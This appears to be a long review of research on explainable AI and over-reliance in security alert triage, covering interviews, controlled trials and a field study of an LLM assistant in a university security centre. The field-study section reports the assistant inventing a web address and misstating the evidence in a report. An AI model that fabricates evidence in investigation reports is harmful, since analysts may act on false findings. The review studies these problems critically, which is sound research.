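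The researchers could not produce the lists that respondents rated above 4. They estimated that the high miss rates roughly match a ranking by raw errors from one of their detectors on SWaT, and that the medium rates match their best combination of methods. Results across their three test systems were similar. With raw errors from the neural networks, the top five omitted the manipulated component in 37% to 45% of detected cases, and the top ten omitted it in 28% to 34%. The newer conditional attribution method still had a miss rate of about 31% for its top ten. Respondents would therefore probably have rated current lists between slightly and moderately useful.

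Fung and colleagues conclude that operators prefer lists of 10 to 20 components. The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the longer lists usually also had lower miss rates. At a 10% miss rate, the five-component list scored 4.14 and the twenty-component list scored 3.14. The shorter list also scored higher at 30% and 40%, the two tied at 20%, and the longer list scored slightly higher only at 5%. Respondents seem to have cared mostly about misses and, when miss rates were equal, to have liked a short list at least as much as a long one.

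The gap at 10% may also have arisen because respondents compared each rate with the other two for the same list. Ten per cent was the best of the three rates for five components but the middle one for twenty. Small differences mean little with seven respondents, because one person changing one rating by a point would have moved the average by 0.14.

The written answers varied more than the averages suggest. Two people generally wanted more information, while a third wanted less because each false lead takes effort to investigate. The two respondents from electric power doubted that operators or their organisations would trust a model with a high error rate. One respondent preferred a list of at most ten sensors with few errors, though this depended on how much testing it would take to identify the real cause. That condition makes sense at a waterworks, where checking a reading may take a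 minute but checking a valve may require a drive to another site.

Respondents expected to use the lists to see how components relate or to choose diagnostic tests, or to combine the lists with control-system logs. Some already had trouble with alerts that lacked context, and three complained of false positives, which one respondent called "wild goose chases".

### Interviews about current practice in industry

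The Carnegie Mellon group later interviewed 18 people who work on protecting industrial control systems about what they already do with alarms (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2025, *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*). The practitioners often struggled with tasks after detection, especially diagnosing an alarm. The researchers therefore propose building AI tools for diagnosis and for improving alarm rules, whereas most earlier work focused on detecting anomalies.

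The 2024 poster *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* shows where such tools could fit by dividing the work into setting up detection before an incident, diagnosing and responding to alarms during it, and improving the alarm system afterwards. An explanation that arrives too late for the operator could still help in the last stage. For example, engineers might find that the same harmless valve test caused thirty alarms in a month.

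Barriers to adoption in the 2025 interviews included limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology. Explaining each alert would not remove either barrier. A utility that does not record its valve positions cannot train a detector on them, and a buyer who distrusts a vendor may also distrust the vendor's explanations. Fung and colleagues recommend interactive pilot projects in which vendors demonstrate how their models work. A pilot would also let staff see how the system fails at their own plant before they depend on it.

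Interviews across industry more broadly suggest that rules are still the norm. In *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime* (2024), every participant used rules that their company had defined, such as an allowed range of 10% to 30% for some value, and some also used AI. Three participants received an email whenever the system detected a possible anomaly, but ignored these emails because too many were false alarms. This is more informative than a stated preference because it describes what people did. Since they ignored the emails, a better explanation in them would have had no effect.

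### Language models and the work of checking them

The four explanations that Mink and colleagues described date from before most analysts had a language model to consult. More recently, Yong Wong, Luo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 security professionals from 26 organisations about how AI is changing their work. According to Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, both that study and one of Reddit discussions found substantial use of language models, along with concerns about reliability, verification, data leaks and guidance from employers. In Banstola and colleagues' own interviews, one analyst said that being able to "see the pathway" to their AI assistant's conclusion would make them trust it more.

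People who already use AI also report that deciding when to trust it is a burden. ITPro's *Cyber professionals are flocking to AI tools* describes a survey in which nearly half of the security professionals said AI had reduced their stress at work and 32% said it had increased it. Those under more stress were more likely to spend a long time deciding whether to trust its output. Nine in ten had seen an AI recommendation lead to a wrong outcome, and half said their organisation holds the human decision-maker responsible. Some people may therefore want explanations partly to protect themselves, because an explanation can help them justify approving an action that stopped a pump, even if it didn't improve the decision.

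### The limits of asking

The interview studies are better for discovering concerns than for measuring how common they are. Mink and colleagues stopped recruiting when new interviews added no new themes about machine learning, and Alahmadi and colleagues found nothing new after the 19th interview. Such samples can show that practitioners fear misleading explanations, but not what share of the profession does. Even if Mink and colleagues' 18 participants had been a random sample, a count of ten would be compatible with about 31% to 78% of practitioners, and neither study sampled at random. Alahmadi and colleagues also reached staff through senior managers, and some organisations reviewed the survey before passing it on, which may have made people more guarded.

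A larger survey, ISC2's *Rethinking AI Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026), draws on 856 professionals, but all of them use AI in their jobs. The sample therefore excludes people who tried AI and stopped using it, or whose plants do not allow it.

Few participants in these studies work in plants. The seven SOCs that Alahmadi and colleagues visited belonged to security, defence and aerospace organisations, and five of them monitored other companies' systems as a service. *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (2026) interviewed people in finance and consulting. A survey in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) had six respondents, one of them from the energy sector. It tested whether language models could answer such surveys in place of experts. If they can, surveys would become cheaper, but the answers would still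 be opinions about tools, given by a model with no experience of operational decisions such as whether to stop a pump.

The 2025 interviews by Fung and colleagues are the closest match to critical infrastructure. The related poster lists engineers, vendors and consultants among the interviewees. Vendors and consultants may know the equipment well, but they do not do the job of the operators who receive alarms.

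Hypothetical examples also give people information they would lack at work. The seven survey respondents could weigh a list of five suspects against its stated miss rate of 30%. An operator sees only the list, and has to learn from experience how often it is wrong. Because real attacks are rare, that experience will consist almost entirely of false alarms.

Analysts may not know what information they use. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), researchers showed 12 employees of a working SOC real alarms from their own centre and asked for a verdict and a justification. The verdicts were right in 83% of cases, but correct justifications were rare. Some analysts may have guessed, and others may have recognised a pattern they could not put into words. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 11 of 20 practitioners said they sometimes rely on experience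 and intuition to detect attacks.

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* argues that weak justifications would point to a need for better decision support. Weak justifications also limit what designers can learn from interviews, because an analyst who cannot say why a verdict was right may ask for an explanation that leaves out the detail that led to that verdict.

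## Controlled experiments on trust and reliance

Experiments can measure how often people follow a system when it is wrong, which interviews cannot. In a trial with 167 professional analysts, those who saw an AI agent's verdicts missed 46% of the attacks that the agent had called harmless, while those working without the agent missed 17% of attacks of the same kind. Most other experiments with security tools have used students, novices or simulated analysts. The experiment closest in subject to explaining intrusion alerts, a study of drones, has the further problem that most of its results are identical to those of an earlier experiment on loans.

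### Dashboard against conversation in a drone study

Nguyen and colleagues chose the best of six detectors for drone traffic and asked 57 people to check its alerts. All of them had some experience with AI or machine learning, but the study does not say whether any worked in security or flew drones. It divided them evenly among three conditions, with 19 people in each:

- No explanation: participants saw only the detector's verdict.
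- Dashboard: they could also open panels with SHAP values, counterfactuals, the general effect of each feature and a tool for trying out other values.
- Conversation: they could ask a language model about the alert, and it answered using the same evidence as the dashboard.

All participants judged the same 20 alerts. The detector was right on 14 and wrong on six. The researchers mixed high and low confidence scores among the right and wrong verdicts, so that participants could not do well just by following the high-confidence verdicts. Participants recorded a judgement before using the interface and another afterwards.

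These two judgements make it possible to calculate relative AI reliance (how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice) and relative self-reliance (how often people who were right keep their answer despite wrong advice), the two ratios introduced earlier. Suppose a participant is right at first on four alerts that the detector gets wrong, but keeps the correct answer on only one. Relative self-reliance is then 25%, and keeping one more correct answer would have raised it to 50%. The study included only six wrong verdicts, so each person's self-reliance is based on at most six alerts.

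The study reports these averages:

| Measure | No explanation | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Agreement with the detector | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

Accepting every detector verdict unread would have given an accuracy of 0.70. The dashboard group exceeded this by less than 0.05, and the conversation group by even less. When the detector wrongly contradicted a correct judgement, people in the conversation group kept their judgement only 11% of the time. Yet they rated their interface slightly more useful than the dashboard group rated theirs (4.10 against 3.90).

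Nguyen and colleagues report only overall tests of whether the three conditions differ, not pairwise tests. Even taken at face value, the results therefore do not establish that conversation was worse than the dashboard.

### The same figures in a loan experiment

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications with help from an AI system. Three columns of their results table cover people who had no explanation, a dashboard, or a conversation run by a language model. For agreement, switching and both reliance measures, the averages, standard deviations and test statistics in these columns are identical to those in the drone study. In the accuracy row, only two averages differ, at 0.65 and 0.63 in the loan experiment and 0.74 and 0.71 in the drone study. The drone study does not cite the loan experiment.

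Two experiments with different people and different tasks would not produce so many identical figures by chance. The figures also fit the loan experiment better than the drone experiment. The test statistic, H, tends to grow with the number of participants when the differences between groups stay the same. Both studies report an H of 38.26 for relative self-reliance. A rough calculation from the averages and standard deviations gives about 38 for the loan experiment, which had 306 people in five groups, and about 10 for the drone experiment, which had 57 people in three. The cause of the match is unknown, but unless the researchers can explain it, the drone results should not count as independent evidence.

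Most participants in the loan experiment had no background in machine learning, and none of the tasks involved security. Participants judged ten applications alone, then saw the AI's advice, which was right on seven, and decided again. One group received no explanation, one had a dashboard, and three had different kinds of conversation. Average accuracy ranged from 0.62 to 0.67, with no significant difference between the groups. Every group therefore did worse on average than someone who always accepted the advice, who would have scored 0.70.

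Because each application had only two possible answers, the averages for agreement and accuracy reveal how often people accepted right and wrong advice:

| Condition | Accepted correct advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | about 76% | about 70% |
| Dashboard | about 86% | about 85% |
| Conversation | about 90% | about 87% |
| Conversation meant to encourage evaluation | about 85% | about 85% |
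| Conversation run by a language model | about 87% | about 93% |

All four kinds of explanation made people accept more advice, whether it was right or wrong. With the language model, acceptance rose by about 11 percentage points for correct advice and 23 for wrong advice. In pairwise tests, relative self-reliance was significantly lower in every group with explanations than in the group without, and significantly lower with the language model than with the dashboard.

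The questionnaires alone would not have shown most of this. Participants who used the dashboard or the simpler conversations found the system more understandable and predictable, but their general trust in it did not rise significantly. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. Consistent with this, participants who talked to the language model were worse than the other groups given explanations at naming the features that mattered most to the AI.

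### Professional analysts and an agent's mistakes

The best evidence from security professionals comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), which tested a Microsoft product that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, but the trial used outside analysts, assigned them to groups at random and deliberately included mistakes by the agent.

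Each analyst triaged 25 emails. A control group of 52 worked without AI. A second group of 56 saw the agent's verdict on the main screen and could open a file with a short reason for it. They also knew that its accuracy was about 80% for "malicious" verdicts and 95% for "not malicious" ones. A third group of 59 received the emails in the agent's order of priority but did not know that an agent was involved.

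The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so the researchers created some. To make it miss an attack, they reversed its verdict and attached a generic reason that suited a harmless email of the same kind. The results for the first two groups were:

| The agent's verdict | What the analyst did | With the agent | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly | Identified the attack | 88% | 82% |
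| Malicious, wrongly | Called a harmless email malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious, correctly | Recognised the harmless email | 86% | 65% |
| Not malicious, wrongly | Missed the attack | 46% | 17% |

The first two differences could be chance, but the last two are significant. Analysts did not agree with the agent's alarms noticeably more often than colleagues who relied on their own judgement, but they did accept its reassurance. A plant would face the same danger if an AI system wrongly attributed the stuck water level to a jammed sensor, because an operator might then be less likely to send someone to check the tank.

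Each analyst saw only one attack that the agent had wrongly cleared, so the 46% represents about 26 people and the 17% about nine. The invented mistakes may also be more or less convincing than real ones. Above all, no group saw the verdicts without access to the reasons, so the trial shows that the agent's advice could mislead professionals, but not how much the explanation contributed.

Bono concludes that analysts should not review emails the agent has marked as harmless, since they mostly agree with it. The study's main reported gain, 6.5 times as many attacks found per minute, was calculated for this workflow on the assumption that the agent makes no mistakes. The gain falls to 3.1 times if 20% of the emails are malicious and the agent's precision and recall are both 80%, and to between 2.0 and 2.6 times if 30% are malicious. Every attack the agent marks as harmless then gets through,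 although unaided analysts caught 83% of such attacks in the trial. A company with thousands of reported emails may accept that, but a waterworks should be much more reluctant to let an AI system close alerts about its pumps without human review.

### Four explanation styles for a security copilot

Other experiments compare explanation styles. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) tested four styles for a copilot, an AI assistant that recommends how to classify an alert. The participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each style, as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives.

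| Measure | Confidence display | Written reason | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Mental workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed their first judgement | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

The hybrid style showed a confidence bar first and revealed the reasoning on request. Participants were significantly more accurate with it than with the confidence display or the written reason alone, but its difference from the counterfactual was not significant. Each accuracy figure is based on 96 judgements (24 people judging four alerts per style), so the hybrid's lead over the confidence display is about 16 more correct answers.

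Every condition included an explanation, so even if the hybrid is the best of the four styles, it may be no better than a bare recommendation. Rajhans also does not report how often the copilot was wrong, or how well people did in those cases. If the copilot was usually right, a style that simply persuaded people to agree with it would also have raised their accuracy. Rajhans notes that novices tended to accept the written reasons uncritically but gives no separate results for analysts and students.

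Two of the study's labels overstate what it measured. "Trust calibration" should mean that trust matches the system's reliability, but here it is a questionnaire score that rises with stated trust. The questionnaire is hard to check because its source is missing from the reference list. The study also calls the hybrid's 23% a rate of "justified" reversals, but its definition counts any change of judgement after reading the explanation.

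### Selecting the evidence an analyst sees

In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant that suggests which evidence to examine for a new alert and leaves the verdict to the user. It learns what to suggest from the information analysts consulted in past investigations, such as packet counts or message contents.

The researchers had no records from real analysts, so they first trained programs to imitate analysts, using two public datasets of network traffic. The assistant raised the simulated analysts' F1 score by 2.5% on one dataset and 9% on the other. The programs accepted a suggestion only if it increased their calculated confidence, and in about 15 cases this turned a right answer into a wrong one. Such a test can show whether the selected information is useful, but not whether a tired person would trust it too much.

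Thirteen people then used the assistant, only one of whom had worked with an intrusion detection system. They classified four alerts in each of three conditions. All three conditions included SHAP explanations and typical values from past data, so the experiment compared how much information people saw, not whether they had an explanation.

| Measure | All the information | Only the assistant's selection | Free to switch between the two |
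|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Seconds per alert | 187 | 142 | 183 |
| Trust in the explanations | 5.23 | 4.95 | 4.94 |

The assistant's own classifications were 75% accurate. When it selected the information people saw, they did better than the assistant alone and better than they had with all the information, which is a rare result. They also worked faster, but their stated trust did not rise, so a buyer who looked only at the trust scores would have chosen the wrong version.

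The sample is very small, however. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 86.5%, which is a rise from 34 to 45 correct answers out of 52. Seven of the 11 additional correct answers came from harmless events that the AI tended to mistake for attacks, and each set of four alerts contained only one of these. The third condition always came last, when participants had been working for more than an hour, so fatigue may explain why accuracy fell again. Singh and colleagues plan to test professional analysts next.

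### Trust signals tested without people

A study of how to display confidence in alert triage left people out altogether. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, used fixed rules to represent how analysts would react to three interfaces. With no confidence score, the simulated analyst escalates an alert if the model puts the probability of an attack at 50% or more. With a raw score, the analyst waits for 70%. The proposed interface corrects the scores so that they match actual frequencies and recommends a threshold based on costs:

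threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. The earlier example of isolating a pump controller uses the same reasoning. Uncertain cases are also escalated.

With a random forest as the detector, missed attacks fell from 27,400 without a score to 77 with the proposed interface, while false alarms rose from 12,034 to 18,007. With a linear model, missed attacks fell from 23,693 to 2,286 and false alarms rose from 12,959 to 20,396. A lower threshold should produce this same pattern. On a network where attacks are much rarer than in the test data, the harm from the extra false alarms could outweigh the benefit of catching more attacks.

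The central question is whether analysts would behave as the rules assume. After fifty false alarms, an analyst may ignore a recommendation to escalate at 9%. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed an experiment to test this with 25 students and 15 practitioners, but have not yet run it.

### Evidence from other fields

Experiments outside security suggest that these problems are common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. The AI systems tested are now out of date, so the averages may not apply to current ones.

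A more lasting finding may be that combining people with AI outperformed either alone when the people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, an operator who knows how a pump behaves may be a much better check on an AI system than a novice with a more detailed explanation.

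The 2023 review *In Search of Verifiability* also found that explanations rarely led to appropriate reliance or helped people using AI outperform the AI alone, though some studies were exceptions. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* draws on the idea that an explanation helps most when people can use it to check the answer, as they can with "Pump running, level unchanged".

More recent evidence shows how easily people take agreement between an AI's assessments as confirmation that its advice is correct. The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, with 240 participants, also varied whether people saw the AI's separate assessments of a car's photographs and specifications. When the two assessments agreed, seeing them led people to accept correct advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but override wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). When the assessments disagreed, seeing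 them made almost no difference.

The agreement between the AI's assessments was not evidence that it was right, because it was right 75% of the time whether or not they agreed. Both assessments came from the same model. A security product could create the same impression by showing that its analyses of network traffic and tank levels both indicate an attack. If one model produced both analyses, an operator should not treat them as independent evidence.

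### Deciding before seeing the advice

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* divides remedies for over-reliance into those that make people consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is.

The best-known remedies in the first group are cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick agreement. For example, a system can withhold its advice until the user has made a judgement. Nguyen and colleagues recommend, but have not tested, a version for security in which operators must link the AI's claim to a specific trend in the data before they confirm a countermeasure.

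In the loan experiment, every participant decided before seeing the advice. With the language model, they still gave up 89% of their correct judgements when the AI wrongly disagreed. Deciding first was clearly not enough to prevent overreliance, but it may have reduced it. The experiment could not test this because it had no group that saw the advice immediately.

Forcing people to think can also make them reject good advice. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports that cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. Singh and colleagues expect under-reliance particularly among experienced analysts, who may already distrust the AI. In a plant, an operator could then dismiss a correct warning about a falsified reading.

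A related approach, evaluative AI, presents evidence for and against each possibility and leaves out the recommendation. One of the conversations in the loan experiment was designed to encourage this kind of evaluation, but it still included the AI's advice. It did not significantly improve trust or reliance over the ordinary conversation. ContextBuddy withheld the recommendation in all three conditions, so that choice cannot explain its good result.

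More deliberation takes time. The loan experiment lasted 22 minutes on average without explanations, 34 with the dashboard, 45 to 52 with the simpler conversations and 62 with the language model. These times include instructions and questionnaires, and waiting for the language model's replies probably added some time. If the extra 40 minutes with the language model were spread evenly over the ten decisions, each took about four minutes longer. An analyst who needed four extra minutes per alert could handle at most 15 an hour. The difference was much smaller in the copilot study, where counterfactuals took 4.5 seconds longer per alert than written reasons, though with a higher mental workload.

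A security centre could therefore hardly require a considered first judgement on every alert, but it could require one before rare and consequential actions, such as isolating a pump controller, as long as the plant can tolerate the delay.

### Showing uncertainty

The simplest remedy in the second group is to show how certain the system is. This can help only if users know what to do with the number and the number is calibrated, meaning that verdicts with 90% confidence are right about nine times in ten.

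Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, tested a more elaborate display on 196 people recruited online, who assessed AI models that recognise handwritten digits. One group saw only accuracy figures. The other also saw a map of the cases where a model's predictions were uncertain, with examples. People who saw the map rated the model with fewer uncertain cases as more trustworthy. But the two groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the explanations or their trust in them, and some people found the map's background colours confusing.

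A technical error left one item out of the trust questionnaire. A larger limitation is that participants never had to accept or reject advice on a particular case. Newen and colleagues therefore show how people rated the models and explanations, but not whether the map would have helped them catch a mistake.

Evidence on how confidence displays affect behaviour is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found no average benefit from displaying confidence, and in the copilot study the confidence display had the lowest accuracy of the four styles. But *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites experiments in which people got better at telling good advice from bad when they learned how likely it was to be correct. The difference may depend on whether the signal identifies the cases where the system tends to fail.

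Rajhans suggests stating such weaknesses in words, for example that the training data did not include this type of device. At the water plant, an operator might read that the detector was not trained on data from this pump running with the outlet valve closed. That gives the operator a more specific reason to check than "72% confidence". The copilot study did not test such messages separately.

### Training on the AI's errors

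People can also learn about a system's weaknesses before they use it. He et al. cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a tutorial on an AI system's limitations reduced over-reliance. *Does More Advice Help?* reports, however, that teaching people about AI has worked only for those with certain characteristics.

Knowing the agent's error rate is probably not enough for analysts to catch its mistakes. The analysts in the phishing trial knew that about 5% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were wrong, and almost half still missed the attack it had cleared. An overall error rate doesn't show which emails to examine more closely. Examples of the agent's mistakes might help with that, if the mistakes share a recognisable pattern.

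Operators may not get those examples on the job, because a missed attack may go unnoticed for months. A plant could instead run practice sessions with recorded alerts and deliberately include some wrong advice, as the phishing trial did. If staff also recorded a first judgement, supervisors could calculate both reliance measures and see whether people catch more errors after training. The sessions would take operators away from other work, but they would test this ability without risking the water supply.

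## Observation of AI assistants in working security centres

In 14 months of fieldwork at a university security operations centre (SOC), Banstola and colleagues found that analysts reused an AI assistant's text in 91% of the tickets they gave it, although using it was voluntary. The researchers did not measure how often the assistant was right. Field evidence is scarce. Only a small subset of the 87 core studies of alert screening that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed had evidence from working SOCs.

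### A SHAP tool that analysts rarely opened

*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt by Sandia National Laboratories to add explanations to live incident handling. A model classified PDF files and macros (small programs inside documents) as malicious, benign or uncertain. The new tool used TreeSHAP to show the ten features that contributed most to each classification. A team of eleven analysts could open the tool when they handled an alert.

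Nyre-Yu and colleagues logged the team's activity for 36 days before they introduced the tool and 43 days afterwards. Analysts selected 17 of 2,834 alerts for deeper investigation. They opened an older explanation in two of the nine cases before the change and the new one in two of the eight cases after it. The researchers considered the deployment a failure for incident handling.

The tool was in a separate program from the analysts' main screen, and some analysts had missed the training. But the researchers also concluded that they had misjudged the analysts' task. Analysts wanted to know whether a file was malicious, and they could decide faster by examining the file itself and consulting other tools than by working out why one of several detectors had flagged it. Feature names such as "pdf text keyword view" were hard to interpret, and the tool did not show which part of the PDF had produced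 them.

The paper also says that the explanations did not improve analysts' accuracy, but analysts opened only two explanations, which is too few to show that. The logs also recorded only whether analysts agreed with the model, not whether the analysts were right. Only one analyst completed the trust questionnaire. The people who maintained the model had more use for explanations, because their job included finding and correcting its mistakes. *More Questions than Answers?* (Suh, Alperin and colleagues, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2024) also reports challenges in fitting explainable AI into cybersecurity analysts' work.

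### What 45 analysts asked GPT-4

A language model lets analysts choose what they want explained. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 over ten months in 2023 and 2024. About 31% of the queries were about commands, and analysts often asked what a command did. Another 22% were requests for help with writing, such as rewording an incident description, and 11% were about code.

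Only about 4% of analysts' queries to GPT-4 asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues infer that analysts prefer evidence and context to recommendations, as practitioners also say in interviews. But the set-up may also have discouraged requests for verdicts. GPT-4 had no access to the internet or the company's internal systems, and analysts were not allowed to give it confidential data, so it could explain a command but could not investigate the alert the command came from.

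Use varied widely among the 45 analysts. One sent about 600 queries, while 34 used the model only lightly. One person stopped using it after two wrong answers in a row, and another stopped after it refused a request.

The study did not measure whether GPT-4's answers were correct or whether they led to better or faster decisions. CSIRO, the Australian research agency that worked with eSentire, plans a follow-up study that will use two years of data and examine analysts' experiences more closely.

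### How the South Florida assistant investigates a ticket

Two doctoral students from the University of South Florida joined the university SOC as Tier 1 analysts and built an assistant around the work they were doing. They found that much of a shift went into copying a value from one system, pasting it into the next and waiting for the result. The assistant takes over this part of the job. A typical investigation runs as follows:

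1. Read the ticket and look up the outside address in threat-intelligence services, which record known malicious addresses.
2. Search the security logs for the internal computer that communicated with that address.
3. Find out which device was using the internal address at the time.
4. Look up the device's registered owner.
5. Write a report with an assessment, a recommendation and the supporting evidence.

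A language model chooses each lookup based on the results so far. It can call only a fixed set of read-only functions, so it cannot disconnect a device, disable an account or close a ticket. A failed investigation wastes time but does not change the systems the SOC protects, although a misleading report could still persuade an analyst to dismiss an attack. The model runs on the SOC's own hardware, which keeps names and internal addresses inside the university.

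The researchers invited other analysts to use the assistant during the last four months of the fieldwork. They gave access only to analysts the SOC's managers considered more experienced, so that mistakes would be less likely to go unnoticed. Six of the ten analysts at the SOC at the time used it, and the detailed results cover 108 tickets from 29 April to 31 July 2026. Three analysts handled 100 of those tickets, so the findings mostly reflect their use of the assistant.

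### What analysts kept from the drafts

The researchers compared each draft with the report the analyst finally filed.

| Part of the draft | Tickets on which the analyst kept it |
|---|---|
| Some or all of the text | 98 of 108 (91%) |
| The verdict | 72 of 108 (67%) |
| The recommendation | 74 of 108 (69%) |

Analysts used the text essentially word for word on 35 tickets and wrote their own report on ten. The figure for recommendations overstates agreement because 38 drafts had a benign verdict and recommended no action. Analysts removed the recommendation from 34 of the other 70.

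Analysts often knew something that the assistant could not look up. Of the 40 alerts the assistant marked as uncertain, analysts closed 26 as benign. Fifteen of these involved a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Attackers use such services, but so do students. The analysts knew that student use was normal on their network, which a better explanation of the model's reasoning would not have revealed.

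### Whether easier checking increased use

At first, the assistant reported the results of its lookups as text. Analysts were unwilling to accept even correct results, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. In more than four weeks, the analysts used the assistant on only three tickets.

On 28 May, the researchers added screenshots. Whenever the assistant looked something up, a program also opened the matching page and captured it. The language model could produce only text, so it could not invent the image. On 17 July, the researchers added a report layout based on analysts' feedback. Analysts could also write their own instructions for how the assistant should investigate and report.

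The assistant handled 1.4% of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks and 47.9% in the last four. Its drafts became more similar to the final reports. A report written from scratch typically scores about 50% for similarity to the draft, because both mention the same addresses and alerts.

| Tickets compared | Number | Median similarity of draft and final report |
|---|---|---|
| Before screenshots | 3 | 50.0% |
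| After screenshots | 105 | 96.7% |
| Original instructions | 38 | 69.8% |
| Instructions with the new layout | 15 | 94.2% |
| Analyst's own instructions | 55 | 98.2% |

Banstola and colleagues conclude that ease of verification is the key to adoption. This is plausible, since analysts had rejected correct text that they could not easily check. But the SOC's analysts always attached screenshots to their reports, and before 28 May they had to open each system to take them, so the assistant saved little work. From that date, the assistant's drafts included screenshots, which made them both easier to check and nearly ready to file. The study cannot separate these two effects.

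Three tickets are a very small baseline, and the researchers call the before-and-after comparison descriptive. By the last four weeks, analysts had more practice, a new layout and their own instructions. People who liked the assistant were probably more willing to write instructions for it. A draft in an analyst's preferred style also needs less editing, even if its verdict is wrong.

A trial could separate the screenshots' convenience from their use in checking the assistant by giving them to some analysts only after those analysts had recorded a verdict. This group would save the same work on the report but could not use the screenshots to check the assistant before recording a verdict.

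### Errors found and errors that could have gone unnoticed

No independent analyst reinvestigated the tickets, so the study gives no error rate for the assistant or for the people using it. On seven tickets, the assistant labelled an alert malicious but the analyst closed it as benign. The researchers consider one of these a clear error by the assistant and the other six matters of judgement.

In the clear error, the alert included a link to a known malware sample as background information. The assistant wrote as though the sample had been found on the computer, although nothing connected the two. It also looked the sample up in a malware database, but a screenshot of that page, though genuine, would have been irrelevant.

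On another ticket, the assistant invented a web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any lookup. The analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from. Analysts also added their own screenshots to 51 reports, so they were still consulting other sources on many tickets.

However, the published counts imply that analysts made the assistant's verdict less severe on 34 tickets and more severe on only two. The assistant called 38 tickets benign, and analysts closed all of them as benign. All 38 may have been harmless, since most alerts are. But if the assistant had missed an attack and the analyst had agreed, the study would have counted the assistant's draft as successfully reused. Missed attacks were the type of mistake that misled professionals most in the phishing trial.

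Banstola and colleagues think the analysts' behaviour eases the concern about over-reliance, but that seems too optimistic without a measure of missed attacks. They also acknowledge that the analysts used an unofficial tool at their own risk, and that formal approval might change how much people trust it. By the end of the study, one of the heaviest users said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion" (the assistant's name). In interviews with 25 SOC practitioners for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) also heard concerns about human factors that lead to over-reliance.

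Newcomers may need closer supervision when they use AI assistants. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes six months inside a multinational company's SOC, where the researchers built language-model tools with its staff. Two of the researchers also took part in the South Florida study. The 18 participants generally treated the output as provisional, but one new recruit described starting investigations with the tool that suggests an incident's root cause. Newcomers have less local knowledge to help them recognise a wrong suggestion. The researchers did not measure how often this happened.

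### How much time the assistant saved

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the three heaviest users saved 30% to 50% of their time on each ticket. The SOC had no records of how long tickets took by hand, so the researchers compared the times they measured with the analysts' own estimates.

| Analyst | Estimated time by hand | Median time with the assistant | Analyst's estimate of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
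| A2 | 10–20 minutes | 9.9 minutes | About half |
| A3 | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a new kind of alert | 7.6 minutes | About 40% |
| A5 | 8 minutes if routine, 20–30 if complex | 20.6 minutes | 10 minutes |

The measured times include interruptions, so they may understate the saving. But analysts chose which tickets to give the assistant, and they may have chosen easier ones. The figures for A5 are hard to reconcile, because a ten-minute saving is impossible on a ticket that takes eight minutes. A5 may have been thinking of complex tickets, but the median time with the assistant was no shorter than the lower estimate for complex tickets.

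The three analysts felt that the assistant saved time, but the size of the saving is uncertain, and the comparison cannot show whether faster work led to more mistakes. A2 said the assistant left more time to investigate tickets in depth, which could be more useful than closing them faster if the extra investigation finds attacks.

### Evidence and accounts of reasoning

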